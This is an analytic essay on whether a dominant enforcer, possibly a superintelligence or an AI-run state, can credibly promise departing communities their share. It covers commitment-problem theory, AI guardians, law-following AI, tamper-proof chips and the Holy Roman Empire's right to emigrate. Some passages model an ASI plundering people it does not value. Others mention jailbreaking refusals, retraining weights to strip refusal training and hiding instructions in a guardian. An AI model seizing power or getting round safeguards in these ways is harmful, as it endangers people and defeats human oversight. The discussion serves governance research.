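Suppose a majority and a minority are dividing a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war. A minority with a 40% chance of winning now can expect 30 from fighting. In a few years its chance will have fallen to 15%, and it could expect only 5. The majority can expect 50 from a war today, so it would rather give the minority 35 and keep 65 in peace. However, once the majority is stronger, it will need to offer only 5 to prevent a rebellion. The minority foresees this and fights now for its 30, although both sides would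 have preferred the peaceful deal. Fearon applied the argument to the Serbs of Croatia, who took up arms in 1991 when the country was leaving Yugoslavia.

Fearon also described three kinds of commitment problem that lead to war between states. Powell (2006) argues that all three share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power that the rising side can't credibly promise not to exploit. Elections can also cause such a shift. In *Credible Power Sharing Agreements*, a study of negotiated transitions to democracy, the majority party may be very cooperative before the vote and turn repressive once it controls the army and police, so the minority may try to secede first. *Enforcing Alone* points out that when one group dominates both the economy and the government, its guarantees of a minority's property may not be fully credible, even if the two groups have never fought.

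In a state that is automating its army and its economy, soldiers, engineers and taxpayers are all in the position of Fearon's minority. They can bargain while the enforcer needs them, but their bargaining power shrinks every year. They have good reason to demand their exit share early. They may also see a reason to resist early, so a guarantee that nobody believes could cause a conflict that a credible one would have prevented. However, a minority that wins a war of secession escapes the majority's control, while people who leave a dominant enforcer early will still be within its reach when it is stronger.

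### Promises without a court

A bank can trust a borrower's promise to repay because a court can take his house if he doesn't. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that bargains with whoever controls the state lack this support, because no outside party has the power to enforce them. He was responding to the political Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on efficient policies whoever has the power. If leavers could make better use of an island than the enforcer, the theorem implies that they could pay the enforcer to leave them alone. By Acemoglu's argument, they couldn't rely on that deal, because the enforcer could take the payment and then the island.

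Some experimental evidence supports him. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which commitment problems mattered and players generally reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when some players had more ways than others and when using them redistributed political power. But experimenters can hold players to the rules of a game, and Acemoglu argues that nobody can do this to a ruler.

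Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England's government became able to make credible promises to its lenders after the revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had forced their subjects to lend them money and then delayed repayment. After the revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and judges became more independent of the Crown. Lenders could trust these limits because Parliament had just helped to remove a king who overstepped his powers. The government soon borrowed far more than before, and eventually at much lower interest rates.

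Critics doubt that 1688 made so much difference. Gregory Clark examined returns on land and private capital and found no sign that the revolution had made property more secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that interest on the government's debt stayed high for decades afterwards and depended heavily on wars and political instability. If they are right, lenders take a long time to believe in new limits on a ruler, and people who want to leave would have to decide much sooner whether to trust them. Even on North and Weingast's account, the limits held because Parliament could threaten to remove another king, and it had needed a Dutch army to remove James II.

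### Giving the other side a vote

Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a solution to a commitment problem. Suppose the poor would gain 50 from a revolt and can revolt only this year. The rich offer them 10 a year for ten years, which is worth 100 if nobody discounts the future. But the poor expect the payments to stop once the threat of revolt has passed, so they value the offer at 10 and revolt. If the rich give them the vote instead, the majority will set taxes from then on. The rich could then stop the payments only through a coup or with broad consent, so the poor can count on something close to 100.

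Elites made this concession because they feared revolution. Goldstein and Salib accept that if the risk of revolt fell to zero, elites would have no special incentive to share their wealth. They doubt the risk will fall that far, partly because AI systems might bargain with the rulers. But the systems would negotiate for themselves, and people on an island would benefit only if the systems chose to include them.

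Another weakness of relying on voting to protect people who leave is that they no longer have a vote. Once the settlers have gone, the people who stayed could vote to take the island back. Those who expect to leave one day have a selfish reason to vote against this, but the rest do not. And if the army is automated, whoever commands it might be able to cancel elections as easily as the exit guarantee.

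Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, proposes a solution for an elite that can't commit itself to leaving other people's property alone. The elite can take what everyone else produces and either divide it among its members or spend it on a public good, such as roads, that benefits everyone. The others expect it to divide what it takes, so they don't invest. Admitting more people to the elite shrinks each member's share but not the value of the roads to each person. Suppose each unit spent on roads is worth 0.05 to everybody. In an elite of ten, each member gets 0.1 of every unit the elite divides, so they prefer to divide it. In an elite of twenty, each would get only 0.05 and would do just as well from roads. After admitting ten more people, the elite no longer has a reason to prefer dividing what it takes, and those still outside can invest without fear of losing everything.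 Langtry thinks China's reforms after 1978 fit this pattern, since they extended property rights and improved roads and laws without giving anybody the vote.

This works less well for people who leave, since they won't be there to use the roads. The elite also widens its membership only to get other people to invest. In Langtry's model, the elite is less inclined to widen its membership when more goods exist that nobody had to work for. Most of what an enforcer's machines produce would be that kind of good to the enforcer.

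### A market for theft

Thompson applies the economics of rulers and bandits to a very dangerous enforcer, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. The ASI wants zinc, which people produce, and can either buy or take it. The ASI buys the zinc if a government is strong enough to punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson then considers an ASI that is too strong for the government to punish but has equally strong neighbours.

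People can now respond to theft by moving part of their production to a neighbour's territory, and they do so if they would lose less there each year. The neighbour may take less simply because it has less use for zinc. The local ASI therefore considers *skimming*, which means taking little enough that people stay. Suppose stealing brings it 100 in the first year and 20 in each later year, once people have moved, while skimming brings it 60 every year. Skimming then means giving up 40 now for an extra 40 in each later year, so the ASI will skim if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which superintelligences compete for people by robbing them less.

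The more people can take with them, the better this works. If they had to leave most of their equipment behind, the thief might still collect 50 a year after they fled. Skimming would then bring it only 10 a year more than theft, and it would need a discount factor of at least 0.8 to prefer skimming. On these assumptions, a generous exit share also protects people who never leave.

The least likely assumption seems to be that an ASI able to take everything people own can't stop them from leaving with it. An enforcer losing people to its neighbours might close the border, as East Germany did in Berlin in 1961. The neighbours might also agree to turn refugees away. Thompson allows for both possibilities, and for one ASI becoming far stronger than the others.

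### One enforcer and nowhere to go

In that situation, Thompson expects the ASI to tax people rather than take everything they own. Because it can take a share of everything they will ever produce, it has what the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest" in their prosperity. The calculation is the same as for skimming, except that theft lowers the ASI's later income because people stop producing, not because they leave.

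Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the ASI, they can't leave, and the ASI is short-sighted. A digital mind that can back itself up has no natural lifespan, so it should be patient. Some researchers have suggested giving AI systems short-term goals to make them less likely to seek power, but Thompson warns that this could make a powerful system more inclined to plunder.

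Under a single dominant enforcer, the first two conditions already hold, so whether it keeps its promise would depend on its patience. But patience protects only people who produce something the enforcer needs. Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient ASI and thinks it would have little reason to steal, though people might have to pay it to limit the harm it caused them by accident. The claim about stealing is plausible for zinc that people have to refine, but less so for land, ore and sunlight, which an ASI could want without needing anyone to produce them.

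An enforcer with an encompassing interest profits from people's work, so it also has a reason to refuse them permission to leave. Thompson accepts that such an interest is equally compatible with slavery, since a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that this was profitable. An enforcer that doesn't need people's work has little reason to respect their property after they have left.

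Self-interest supports the whole guarantee only in a fairly narrow range between these cases. A captive town might yield 10 a year in taxes, while the same people would work harder as free settlers and bring the enforcer 12 a year through trade. A patient enforcer would then gain both by letting them go and by leaving them alone. Thompson similarly suggests that an ASI might accept a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its takings to encourage people to produce more.

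Outside that range, people would have to rely on what the enforcer values or on technical devices that prevent it from breaking its word. Thompson's ASI cares nothing for people, but an enforcer that owned a galaxy would give up one island even if it cared only slightly about keeping its promises. The outlook is better than the formula suggests because *G* would be tiny compared with the enforcer's wealth. This reasoning fails if the enforcer cares only about getting as much of everything as it can.

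### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest version, the ASI has only one chance to take anything from people, so it gains nothing by sparing them. They respond by producing just enough to live on until it pays them in advance for more. It can't steal zinc they haven't produced, so it may pay. If trade is worth 50 to it and ignoring people is worth 40, it pays as long as it values the delayed zinc at least four fifths as much as zinc today.

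Leavers could borrow part of this idea by insisting on receiving their whole share before they give up their homes. An enforcer that had paid only 10 of the 100 it owed would gain 90 by never paying the rest. But the threat not to work doesn't deter an enforcer that doesn't need workers, and payment in advance doesn't protect property that the enforcer can take back. Thompson's game ends when the trade is complete, but leavers still have to live near the enforcer afterwards.

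Settlers could improve their position by taking things that are worth much more to them than to the enforcer. An enforcer would gain from seizing a shipload of computer chips, but not from seizing medical textbooks or software it already has, and it can't seize an education at all. If the settlers took a share worth 100 to them but only 10 to the enforcer, trade worth 1 a year would protect them from an enforcer with a discount factor of at least about 0.909, instead of 0.990. But some of the most valuable knowledge they could take, such as how to build advanced AI, would also make the settlement look more dangerous.

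### Rival guarantors

If there are several powers, one might enforce another's promise. The political scientist Barbara Walter found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 20% of civil wars. Civil-war negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. But outside powers may have volunteered mainly where peace already looked likely. Settlers would also need their guarantor for much longer than it takes two armies to disarm.

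A guarantor needs the right motives as well as a strong army. *The role of a minority's reference state in ethnic relations* (van Houten, 2009) studies minorities with ties to a foreign state, using cases from Croatia, Transylvania, Estonia and Crimea. In its model, the foreign state can overcome the commitment problem if the other parties see it as militarily strong and "moderately irredentist", meaning somewhat inclined to claim the land where the minority lives. A plausible explanation is that a state with no interest in the minority wouldn't fight for it, while one that badly wanted the land might invade however well the majority behaved, so the majority would have little reason to keep its word.

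The settlers would need a guarantor with a similarly moderate interest in them, and they couldn't be sure that this interest would last. The guarantor's promise has its own commitment problem, since the guarantor might later trade the island away for something it wanted more. The enforcer might also regard a settlement under a rival's protection as the rival's military outpost, which would give it a new reason to attack. If one institution dominates the world, no other power could act as guarantor.

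### Reputation

An enforcer may also keep its word to one community because others are watching. Imagine twenty departing communities, each with property worth 100 and each bringing the enforcer 1 a year through trade. If it robs one and the other nineteen stop trading with it, it loses 20 a year. It therefore robs none of them if its discount factor is at least 100/120, or about 0.833, compared with the 0.990 required if there were only one community.

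But the enforcer could rob all twenty communities on the same day. It would then gain 2,000 and lose 20 a year, and the required discount factor would again be 0.990. Reputation protects communities from an enforcer that can attack only a few of them at a time, but a dominant enforcer might be able to attack them all at once.

The other communities also have to find out what happened. An enforcer that controls communications could hide the seizure, or claim that the settlers were building weapons, and people far away couldn't check. Even if they learned the truth, they would need to be able to withhold something the enforcer wanted. Reputation is therefore most useful early on, while the enforcer still depends on allies, engineers and suppliers who can see how it treats those who leave. As it automates their work, it needs their good opinion less and loses less by breaking its promise.

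## Can AI systems make the promise binding?

Automation gives an enforcer less reason to care about trade or its reputation, but some writers hope it could also offer another way to make the promise binding. If machines guard the border and fly the drones, people might be able to build machines that follow the exit guarantee whatever their owners later want.

### A bargain as an AI system's goal

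*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could hold an institution's values fixed for millions of years. It also suggests that groups that disagree about values could work out a compromise, design AI systems to uphold it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Leavers might welcome this arrangement, which might solve commitment problems if people could build AI systems with any goal they liked.

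The settlers and the enforcer could build such a guardian before anyone sailed. Its goal would be to keep the island in the settlers' hands and to prevent anyone there from building weapons that could threaten the mainland. Engineers from both sides would inspect its training, test it and then give it a fleet of drones. An enforcer that later wanted the island back would have to fight the guardian for it. The settlers could not break the weapons ban either, which might reassure an enforcer that fears a future rival.

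Engineers would have to verify that the AI guardian has the agreed goal, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The leavers would also need their own engineers, because the enforcer's might hide an instruction in the guardian. Once the guardian was running, only someone stronger could undo the bargain. But an enforcer that is already dominant has little reason to arm a guardian it doesn't control. Powers of similar strength might agree to it because each wants the others bound, so leavers have the best chance of getting a guardian before any one power becomes dominant.

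*AGI and Lock-in* points out that the parties could build an arrangement to last a few decades, then extend it as the technology improved and they grew surer of what they wanted. This makes it easier to begin, but it also gives the enforcer, which will probably be stronger by then, a chance to refuse the extension.

Goldstein and Salib accept that deals backed by AI could be very strong and last a very long time, but they don't see why bargainers would prefer them. Liberal societies already have contracts, elections and legislation, which bind people to different degrees and for different lengths of time. This is a good point about most bargains, since two companies would rarely want a supply contract that their successors could never escape. Leavers are different because they will have left behind the courts and elections that give those commitments force. They would probably take the strongest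 commitment on offer, but the enforcer decides what to offer and may well prefer a weaker one.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A less ambitious idea leaves the enforcer in command of its machines but has them refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose this for AI agents, which they define as systems that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. In a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Cullen O'Keefe calls the kind of agent he wants to avoid an "AI henchman", which is perfectly loyal and will break the law to do whatever its principal asks.

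The legal argument starts from the duties of human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, explains that people who act on someone else's behalf must still obey the law and are accountable if they break it. This stops employers from profiting by having employees break the law for them. A machine that carries out any order would remove that check, so O'Keefe and his co-authors want AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for.

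Machines that refuse illegal orders could restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers used to provide. If the legislature had passed an exit guarantee and the president ordered the border drones to turn back a departing ship, the drones would let it through. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before governments entrust AI agents with power, somebody must verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

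O'Keefe's more recent work addresses closely related questions. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars about how to design, evaluate and govern such systems. O'Keefe's page at the Institute for Law & AI lists newer commentaries on AI in the executive branch and on "advice and consent" for major government deployments. That phrase comes from the US Constitution, which requires the Senate's consent to treaties and senior appointments. If a legislature similarly had to approve each major system, someone other than the system's commander would check it.

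However, whoever makes the law can undo this protection. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier post that treats lawless agents as a threat to stabilizing agreements, objected that a law-following system in the 1940s would have handed Jews to the Nazis. The reader added that such a system would also have returned escaped slaves, who were leavers. If the legislature repealed the exit guarantee, the same drones would be stopping ships the next day. Law-following machines can hold a president to what the legislature has decided, but they don't protect leavers if the enforcer writes the laws.

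Laws written for people may also fit machines badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that conduct that is harmless in a human may do harm at the speed and scale of AI, and that legal concepts such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems. If a law forbade officials to obstruct emigrants intentionally, an automated permit office could still obstruct every applicant by sending one more question each week for years, and a court might find that nobody intended it. An exit law would work better if it specified the result, for example by letting applicants leave if they have had no decision within thirty days.

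### Chips that hold their user to a rule

Engineers could build the limits into the hardware an AI system runs on, instead of relying on what the system wants or refuses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each advanced AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This *guarantee processor* can certify facts about the chip's work without revealing the details, such as that training a model took less than a stated amount of computation. It can also block work that breaks a rule. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

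The option closest to an exit guarantee is a *binding commitment*. A chip's owner accepts a rule that cannot be revoked for a fixed period, and the chip can prove to others that the owner has accepted it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners promise to renew each commitment well before it expires. An enforcer that made a ten-year commitment and renewed it every five years would give the settlers at least five years' warning before the commitment lapsed.

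The settlers could check these proofs from their island, but they would have to trust the chips that produced them. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design, monitoring the factories and taking sample chips apart to look for unauthorised changes. A community of two thousand farmers could hardly do this alone, so it would need help from other states. States could also share control of the rules by requiring several governments to approve any change. Even then, a country that makes chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones, and a dominant enforcer would presumably own the factories.

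Petrie and colleagues estimate when an agreement between states would hold. Cheating must give a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race for dominance, developing AI without coordination must carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning must not be much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the peace. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If peace is worth 1, a state that cheats can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so it gains almost nothing. An enforcer that was certain to win could expect 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35, and would cheat. The chips can help preserve an existing balance between rivals but can't create one.

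They also can't detect what people do with the results of a computation. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, and planning a voyage to the island might look much the same whether the ship carries food or soldiers. Chips inside military drones might certify limits on the drones' behaviour, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be very difficult to stop an army from replacing them during a war. The researchers are confident that some version of the technology is feasible, though a highly secure one could take several years to develop.

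The same hardware could improve the exit share. Petrie and colleagues use the term *controlled deployment* for running a developer's AI model on chips that another state holds. The holder can use the model privately and permanently but cannot copy it, alter it or remove its safeguards. A departing community could take such a machine and have medical and engineering advice that the enforcer couldn't withdraw. The enforcer would have less reason to fear that the community would turn the model into a weapon.

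### A great power's promise to other states

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how a country might bind itself before it becomes dominant. In their scenario, other governments expect American AI to give the United States overwhelming military power, and fear that it will use this power for *trampling*, which means threatening their survival as states. These governments might start a war before that happens, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange. To prevent this, the United States would guarantee not to trample them, even if it easily could, though it could still outgrow and out-innovate them. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI will give anyone this much power, but the fear alone could be dangerous.

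They give two reasons why such a guarantee is hard to believe. The first, which they call the *power shift* problem, is that penalties that seem large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich. The second, the *type shift* problem, is that governments and the people in them change, especially once total dominance is within reach.

In a simple model, a penalty can make the promise binding only if the government incurs it by breaking its word. Let *V* be what an aggressive government would gain by attacking its rivals, and let *m* be the loss it accepts as a sign of restraint. If it loses *m* only when it breaks its word, it gets *V* − *m* from attacking and 0 from restraint, so it keeps its word if *m* is at least *V*. If it loses *m* in advance, whatever it does later, it compares *V* − *m* with −*m*, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. With *V* at 500 and *m*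 at 100, it chooses between 400 and −100. An aggressive government will therefore accept the loss in advance in order to be left in peace until it is strong enough to attack.

A large sacrifice made to show good faith proves little on its own, and the penalty for breaking the promise has to be as large as everything the country would gain by breaking it. Damage to the country's reputation is unlikely to be enough, partly because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the voters benefited.

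Patell and Guest recommend combining several modest measures. American diplomats could give regular reassurances. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. This resembles proposals for AI that follows treaties. Such AI would have an advantage for leavers over AI that follows only domestic law, because one party can't rewrite a treaty alone. The government could also appoint leaders with a record of restraint, open secret weapons programmes to more oversight and give Congress more control over first strikes. These measures would make trampling on other countries' sovereignty more awkward and more public, but not impossible.

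They also explore three stronger devices, which they regard as speculative and far outside what the United States would accept today.

- *Escrow*. A third party holds something valuable that the United States forfeits if it breaks its promise. A fixed date for returning it would be useless, because an aggressive government could wait until then. The United States could instead keep many of its AI chips permanently in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, unless American forces seized them first.
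- *Active shields*. These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and each side would have reasons to deceive their sensors. A simpler version disables a missile if it enters a certain country's airspace, so the missile only has to establish where it is and not who started the war.
- *Automatic degradation*. If sensors detect a first strike, the system locks or destroys important assets, for example by cutting off power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure. A complaint of serious non-performance started a clock, and UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm in a military version could be disastrous.

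For the settlers, the geographical limit seems the most useful of these. Drones that stop working within fifty kilometres of the island would protect it without anyone having to judge who was the aggressor. The settlers would still need a way to find out whether the enforcer was building drones without the limit.

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult if rivals are sure that the United States will become dominant and wants to trample them. It is more feasible if they doubt either point. Reassurance then only has to make war seem less attractive, and it may only have to last until the rivals catch up. The settlers are in a harder position because their enforcer is already dominant and they are unlikely to catch up. They also can't threaten a preventive war, and the danger of such a war is the United States' reason to offer its rivals a guarantee.

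### Each system must bind the next

The strongest promise Patell and Guest consider is a *foreclosure guarantee*, which makes trampling impossible or nearly so. Under it, American AI systems would either lack the abilities needed for trampling or refuse to use them, even if the government asked. But AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a system that would never attack another country might help design one that would.

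Patell and Guest suggest that each system could help build only successors that carry the same guarantee, including this condition about successors. The chain would have to be extremely reliable. If each new system had an independent 99% chance of keeping the guarantee, the guarantee would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving a hundred generations. At 99.9%, the chance would be about 90%. If developers replaced their systems twice a year, a hundred generations would take fifty years, and the guarantee is supposed to last much longer.

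The owner could also break the chain deliberately by training a new system without help from the old ones. To rule this out, other countries would have to verify that every AI system they know about carries the guarantee and that no secret ones exist. This might require them to track much of the computing power in the United States. Even if the chain never broke, a restrained system might invent something for peaceful purposes that the government could then use as a weapon without any AI.

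A clause that survives every attempt to remove it would also be hard to correct. Many researchers think people must be able to modify an AI system's goals in order to prevent accidents, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that their solution would probably suppress this ability. If the engineers made a mistake in the first guardian, every later one would inherit it.

### Who may interpret or change the clause?

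Anyone who can keep a border open permanently can also close it permanently. Patell and Guest warn that a technology able to lock in respect for sovereignty could also lock in malicious principles. Petrie and colleagues see a similar potential for abuse in worldwide control of chips. They would reduce it by requiring several major states to approve every rule, though they admit that whoever has the power to set the rules may not want to limit that power. Research meant to protect people who leave could therefore make them worse off if the enforcer is the first to use the results.

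The guardian might help make the promise binding by accepting a change to the guarantee only if both the enforcer and the departing communities agreed. They could then correct mistakes together, but neither could cancel the promise alone. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that an institution might resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as a democratic vote. But a dominant enforcer could threaten the communities until they agreed. To prevent that, the guardian would have to judge whether their consent was free, which is much harder than checking two signatures.

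Somebody also has to decide what the guarantee means in cases its drafters didn't foresee. It might be unclear whether a promise to leave people alone forbids a naval exercise ten miles from their harbour, or whether it still protects settlers who have started to build advanced AI. An AI system that had discussed many such cases with both sides could apply what it had learned to new ones. But if its decisions were final, the settlers would still be subject to a power they couldn't challenge.

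In American law on the use of force, the definition of a term can decide whether a limit applies. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who starts hostilities without approval from Congress must normally end them within sixty days. During the 2011 air strikes on Libya, the government argued that the strikes did not amount to "hostilities", so the limit didn't apply. Patell and Guest find a similar gap in a 2014 bill that would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A strike by AI weapons that used no soldiers and ended in an afternoon might not meet that definition.

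### How well have existing limits held?

Users have often persuaded AI systems to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and Patell and Guest regard reliable refusal as an unsolved technical problem. An enforcer would have an easier method than persuasion, because anyone who has a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can cheaply retrain it to undo some of the usual refusal training. Tests in which outsiders try to trick a system may therefore make it look safer than it would be in its owner's hands.

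Nobody can infer from these commercial failures whether a guardian would fail. Developers of commercial products want to be able to change them, so they have little reason to make refusals that they can't remove. Two parties who distrusted each other would have a different aim if they built a guardian together and sealed its weights inside tamper-proof hardware.

States already use permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Patell and Guest cite them as evidence that a credible lock on weapons is feasible. But these locks restrain individual officers and leave the state free to launch whenever it chooses. A state gains from such a lock, so its willingness to fit one is little evidence of whether it would accept a lock on itself.

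The war powers dispute is closer to what leavers have to fear, because the government was interpreting a limit on its own conduct. It did so despite facing courts, a free press and an upcoming election, and a dominant enforcer might face none of these. But the government's lawyers only had to persuade other people. A sealed device with a fixed definition of hostilities would have stopped the strikes after sixty days whatever the lawyers said, even if their interpretation was correct.

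## What happened when the Holy Roman Empire guaranteed emigration?

The longest trial of a guaranteed right to leave began in 1555, when the Holy Roman Empire let some of its people emigrate for religious reasons. This right, which lawyers called the *jus emigrandi*, remained part of imperial law until the Empire ended in 1806. The Empire was a loose union of several hundred territories in central Europe, ruled by princes, bishops and city councils. Those with a seat in the Imperial Diet, the Empire's assembly, were the *imperial estates*. They shared an emperor and two high courts, but each governed its own territory, and the larger ones had armies.

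### Augsburg, 1555

Some subjects had won a right to leave before religion divided the Empire. Selig's *The Idea and Practice of the Ius Emigrandi* describes how Duke Ulrich of Württemberg, short of money and facing a peasant revolt, had to promise his subjects free departure in 1514. That promise lasted into the nineteenth century, probably because the local assembly that had extracted it went on meeting. Peasants across south-western Germany demanded freedom of movement in 1525, but the princes crushed their rebellion and granted nothing.

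The Reformation forced the princes to reconsider, because once they claimed the power to decide their subjects' religion, they had to deal with those who refused to follow them. In the Peace of Augsburg, the estates agreed that each ruler could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism. Section 24 allowed a subject of either faith to sell his property and leave with his wife and children after paying the customary dues.

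RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555* points out that the Peace excluded Reformation groups other than the Lutherans, including Calvinists and Anabaptists. It is unclear whether serfs could leave. Selig thinks section 24 covered them, but it also preserved lords' existing rights over whether to release them, so a lord with the right to refuse could make a serf stay. The section did not oblige other rulers to admit emigrants. Section 23, in the translation *The Religious Peace of Augsburg, 1555*, even forbade the estates to protect one another's subjects "against their own magistrates". A prince could take in a neighbour's Lutherans after they had left, but he was not supposed to help them leave.

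Historians disagree about whether section 24 gave subjects a right or gave rulers a way to get rid of them. Selig calls it an "emergency right", granted because the princes feared unrest and possibly civil war if dissenters could not leave. Luther wanted it for a similar reason, since he thought Christians should abandon everything and flee a hostile ruler rather than resist him. The introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)* instead describes a right of rulers to make their subjects either accept the official religion or emigrate.

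Suppose a Lutheran baker in a Catholic bishop's town wants to keep his shop and pray quietly at home. He can decline to emigrate if emigration is only his right, but he has to convert or leave if the bishop may make him choose. The wording of section 24 favours the first reading, because it mentions only subjects who want to leave. The second is probably closer to how the Peace worked, since a ruler could forbid every Lutheran service and then tell anyone who complained that they were free to go. Unless an exit guarantee in an AI-enforced order also includes some right to stay, the enforcer could similarly use it to drive out critics and say they chose to leave.

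### Westphalia, 1648

The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, partly over religious grievances that Augsburg had not settled. It ended with the Peace of Westphalia, a pair of treaties signed with Sweden at Osnabrück and with France at Münster. Article V of the Osnabrück treaty (available in English from German History in Documents and Images) greatly improved the position of both dissenters who stayed and those who left.

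If subjects did not share their ruler's faith, how freely they could worship depended on how they had worshipped in 1624. A Lutheran village under a Catholic ruler could go on holding public services if it had held them at any time that year. Because the year was already past, no ruler could manipulate the test. But the date was arbitrary, and a village that had lost its church in 1623 had no claim to get it back.

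Dissenters who could not show that they had held worship in 1624, and people who changed their religion later, had fewer rights. Their rulers had to tolerate them "patiently" and let them pray at home, attend services in neighbouring territories and send their children to schools of their own faith. Nobody could exclude them from guilds, inheritances, hospitals or churchyards because of their religion.

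If he preferred to go, he had better terms than in 1555. He could sell his house or leave it in the care of relatives, and he could come back without a passport as often as he needed to collect debts or attend to a lawsuit. He lost much less by leaving, because he did not have to accept whatever price his neighbours offered in the week he left. But neither treaty gave emigrants any claim on what belonged to the territory as a whole, so the jus emigrandi included nothing like the shares that Steiner or Otsuka would give to leavers.

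The new treaty did not settle the old dispute over expulsion. The introduction in German History in Documents and Images holds that the toleration clause cancelled rulers' right to make subjects choose between conforming and emigrating. But two paragraphs after that clause, the treaty sets out what a subject may do with his property if his lord orders him to emigrate, which suggests that lords could still give such orders. Perhaps the negotiators wanted toleration to be the norm and also wanted to soften the expulsions they expected anyway. Whatever they intended, a ruler who wanted to expel people could find support in the text.

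The emperor's own subjects had weaker protection. Article IV allowed exiles from the hereditary lands of the Habsburgs, the emperor's family, to return home only if they obeyed the laws there, which by then left most Protestants without a church. Exiles whose property had been confiscated before they sided with Sweden or France did not get it back. The emperor, who had the highest duty to uphold the peace, had therefore negotiated an exception for himself. The treaty extended toleration to Calvinists but not to smaller sects, whose members still had no protection.

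### Judges and guarantors

Westphalia provided two kinds of enforcement that Augsburg had lacked. The first was a change in the courts. Under the treaty's German text, *Instrumentum Pacis Osnabrugensis*, the Catholic side chose 26 judges of the Imperial Chamber Court and the Protestant side 24, but equal numbers from each side had to hear any dispute between a Catholic and a Protestant estate. The same rule applied in the Aulic Council, the emperor's own court in Vienna. In the Diet, the Catholic majority could no longer outvote the Protestants on religion, because the two sides had to agree. These rules mainly helped the estates, and a peasant with a grievance did best if a friendly prince took it up.

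The other addition was a duty to defend the treaty. Every party, including Sweden, had to protect its terms against any violator of any religion. If three years of peaceful attempts failed to settle a dispute, all the parties had to help the injured side "with word and deed". Sweden was well placed to do so. The treaty gave it a seat in the Diet and German territory, including part of Pomerania, so it was a foreign power with an army inside the Empire.

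The courts ruled in favour of emigrants, at least once in very broad terms. In 1723 the Aulic Council declared that denying subjects the right to emigrate was contrary to German liberty, even in cases that the Peace of Westphalia did not cover. The emperor stood to gain from this ruling, since he was recruiting German settlers for his own eastern lands. Selig reports that nobody could enforce the decree against the king of Prussia.

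Rulers resisted emigration because they had come to see a large population as a source of wealth and power. One duke complained in 1711 that it would cause great offence if subjects could change their allegiance whenever they liked. Over the following decades, one government after another banned emigration and severely punished those who left and those who recruited them. In 1768 the emperor banned it throughout the Empire, though at least one modern legal historian considers this ban contrary to the Empire's own law. The jus emigrandi had always been a right to leave for religious reasons, so a farmer who wanted better land could not rely on it.

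### Salzburg, 1731

The best-known test of the right came in Salzburg, a Catholic principality in the Alps, and involved people who had not asked to leave. Archbishop Leopold von Firmian had been trying to make his mountain subjects properly Catholic. In June 1731 a Nuremberg publisher printed a document presented as the grievances of 19,000 oppressed Salzburg Protestants. According to *Salzburg Expulsion*, that was far more Protestants than Firmian had expected, and he expelled them because of their numbers and the growing unrest.

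The archbishop issued his decree on 31 October. *The Expulsion of Lutherans, the Salzburgers* (2019) reports that Protestants without property had eight days to leave and those with property had three months. Swabian Trek's *The Expulsion of the Salzburg Lutherans*, a less reliable account, adds that the decree imposed an extra ten per cent tax on whatever the emigrants took with them and forbade them ever to return. If so, it contradicted the treaty's promise that emigrants could come back freely to manage their affairs. According to VFFOW's bibliography *Salzburger Emigration Literatur Teil1*, the decree's title described it as an order about the emigration of "rebellious" subjects in the mountains. The treaty protected dissenters only if they obeyed their ruler in everything else, so by calling them rebels the archbishop could claim that they had forfeited its protection.

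The first exiles, mostly farm servants and labourers, left in late November. They spent the winter wandering through southern Germany looking for somewhere to stay, and many froze to death. The emperor, whose courts were supposed to hear complaints under the treaty, had lent the archbishop troops to help carry out the expulsion. Most of the householders left in April 1732.

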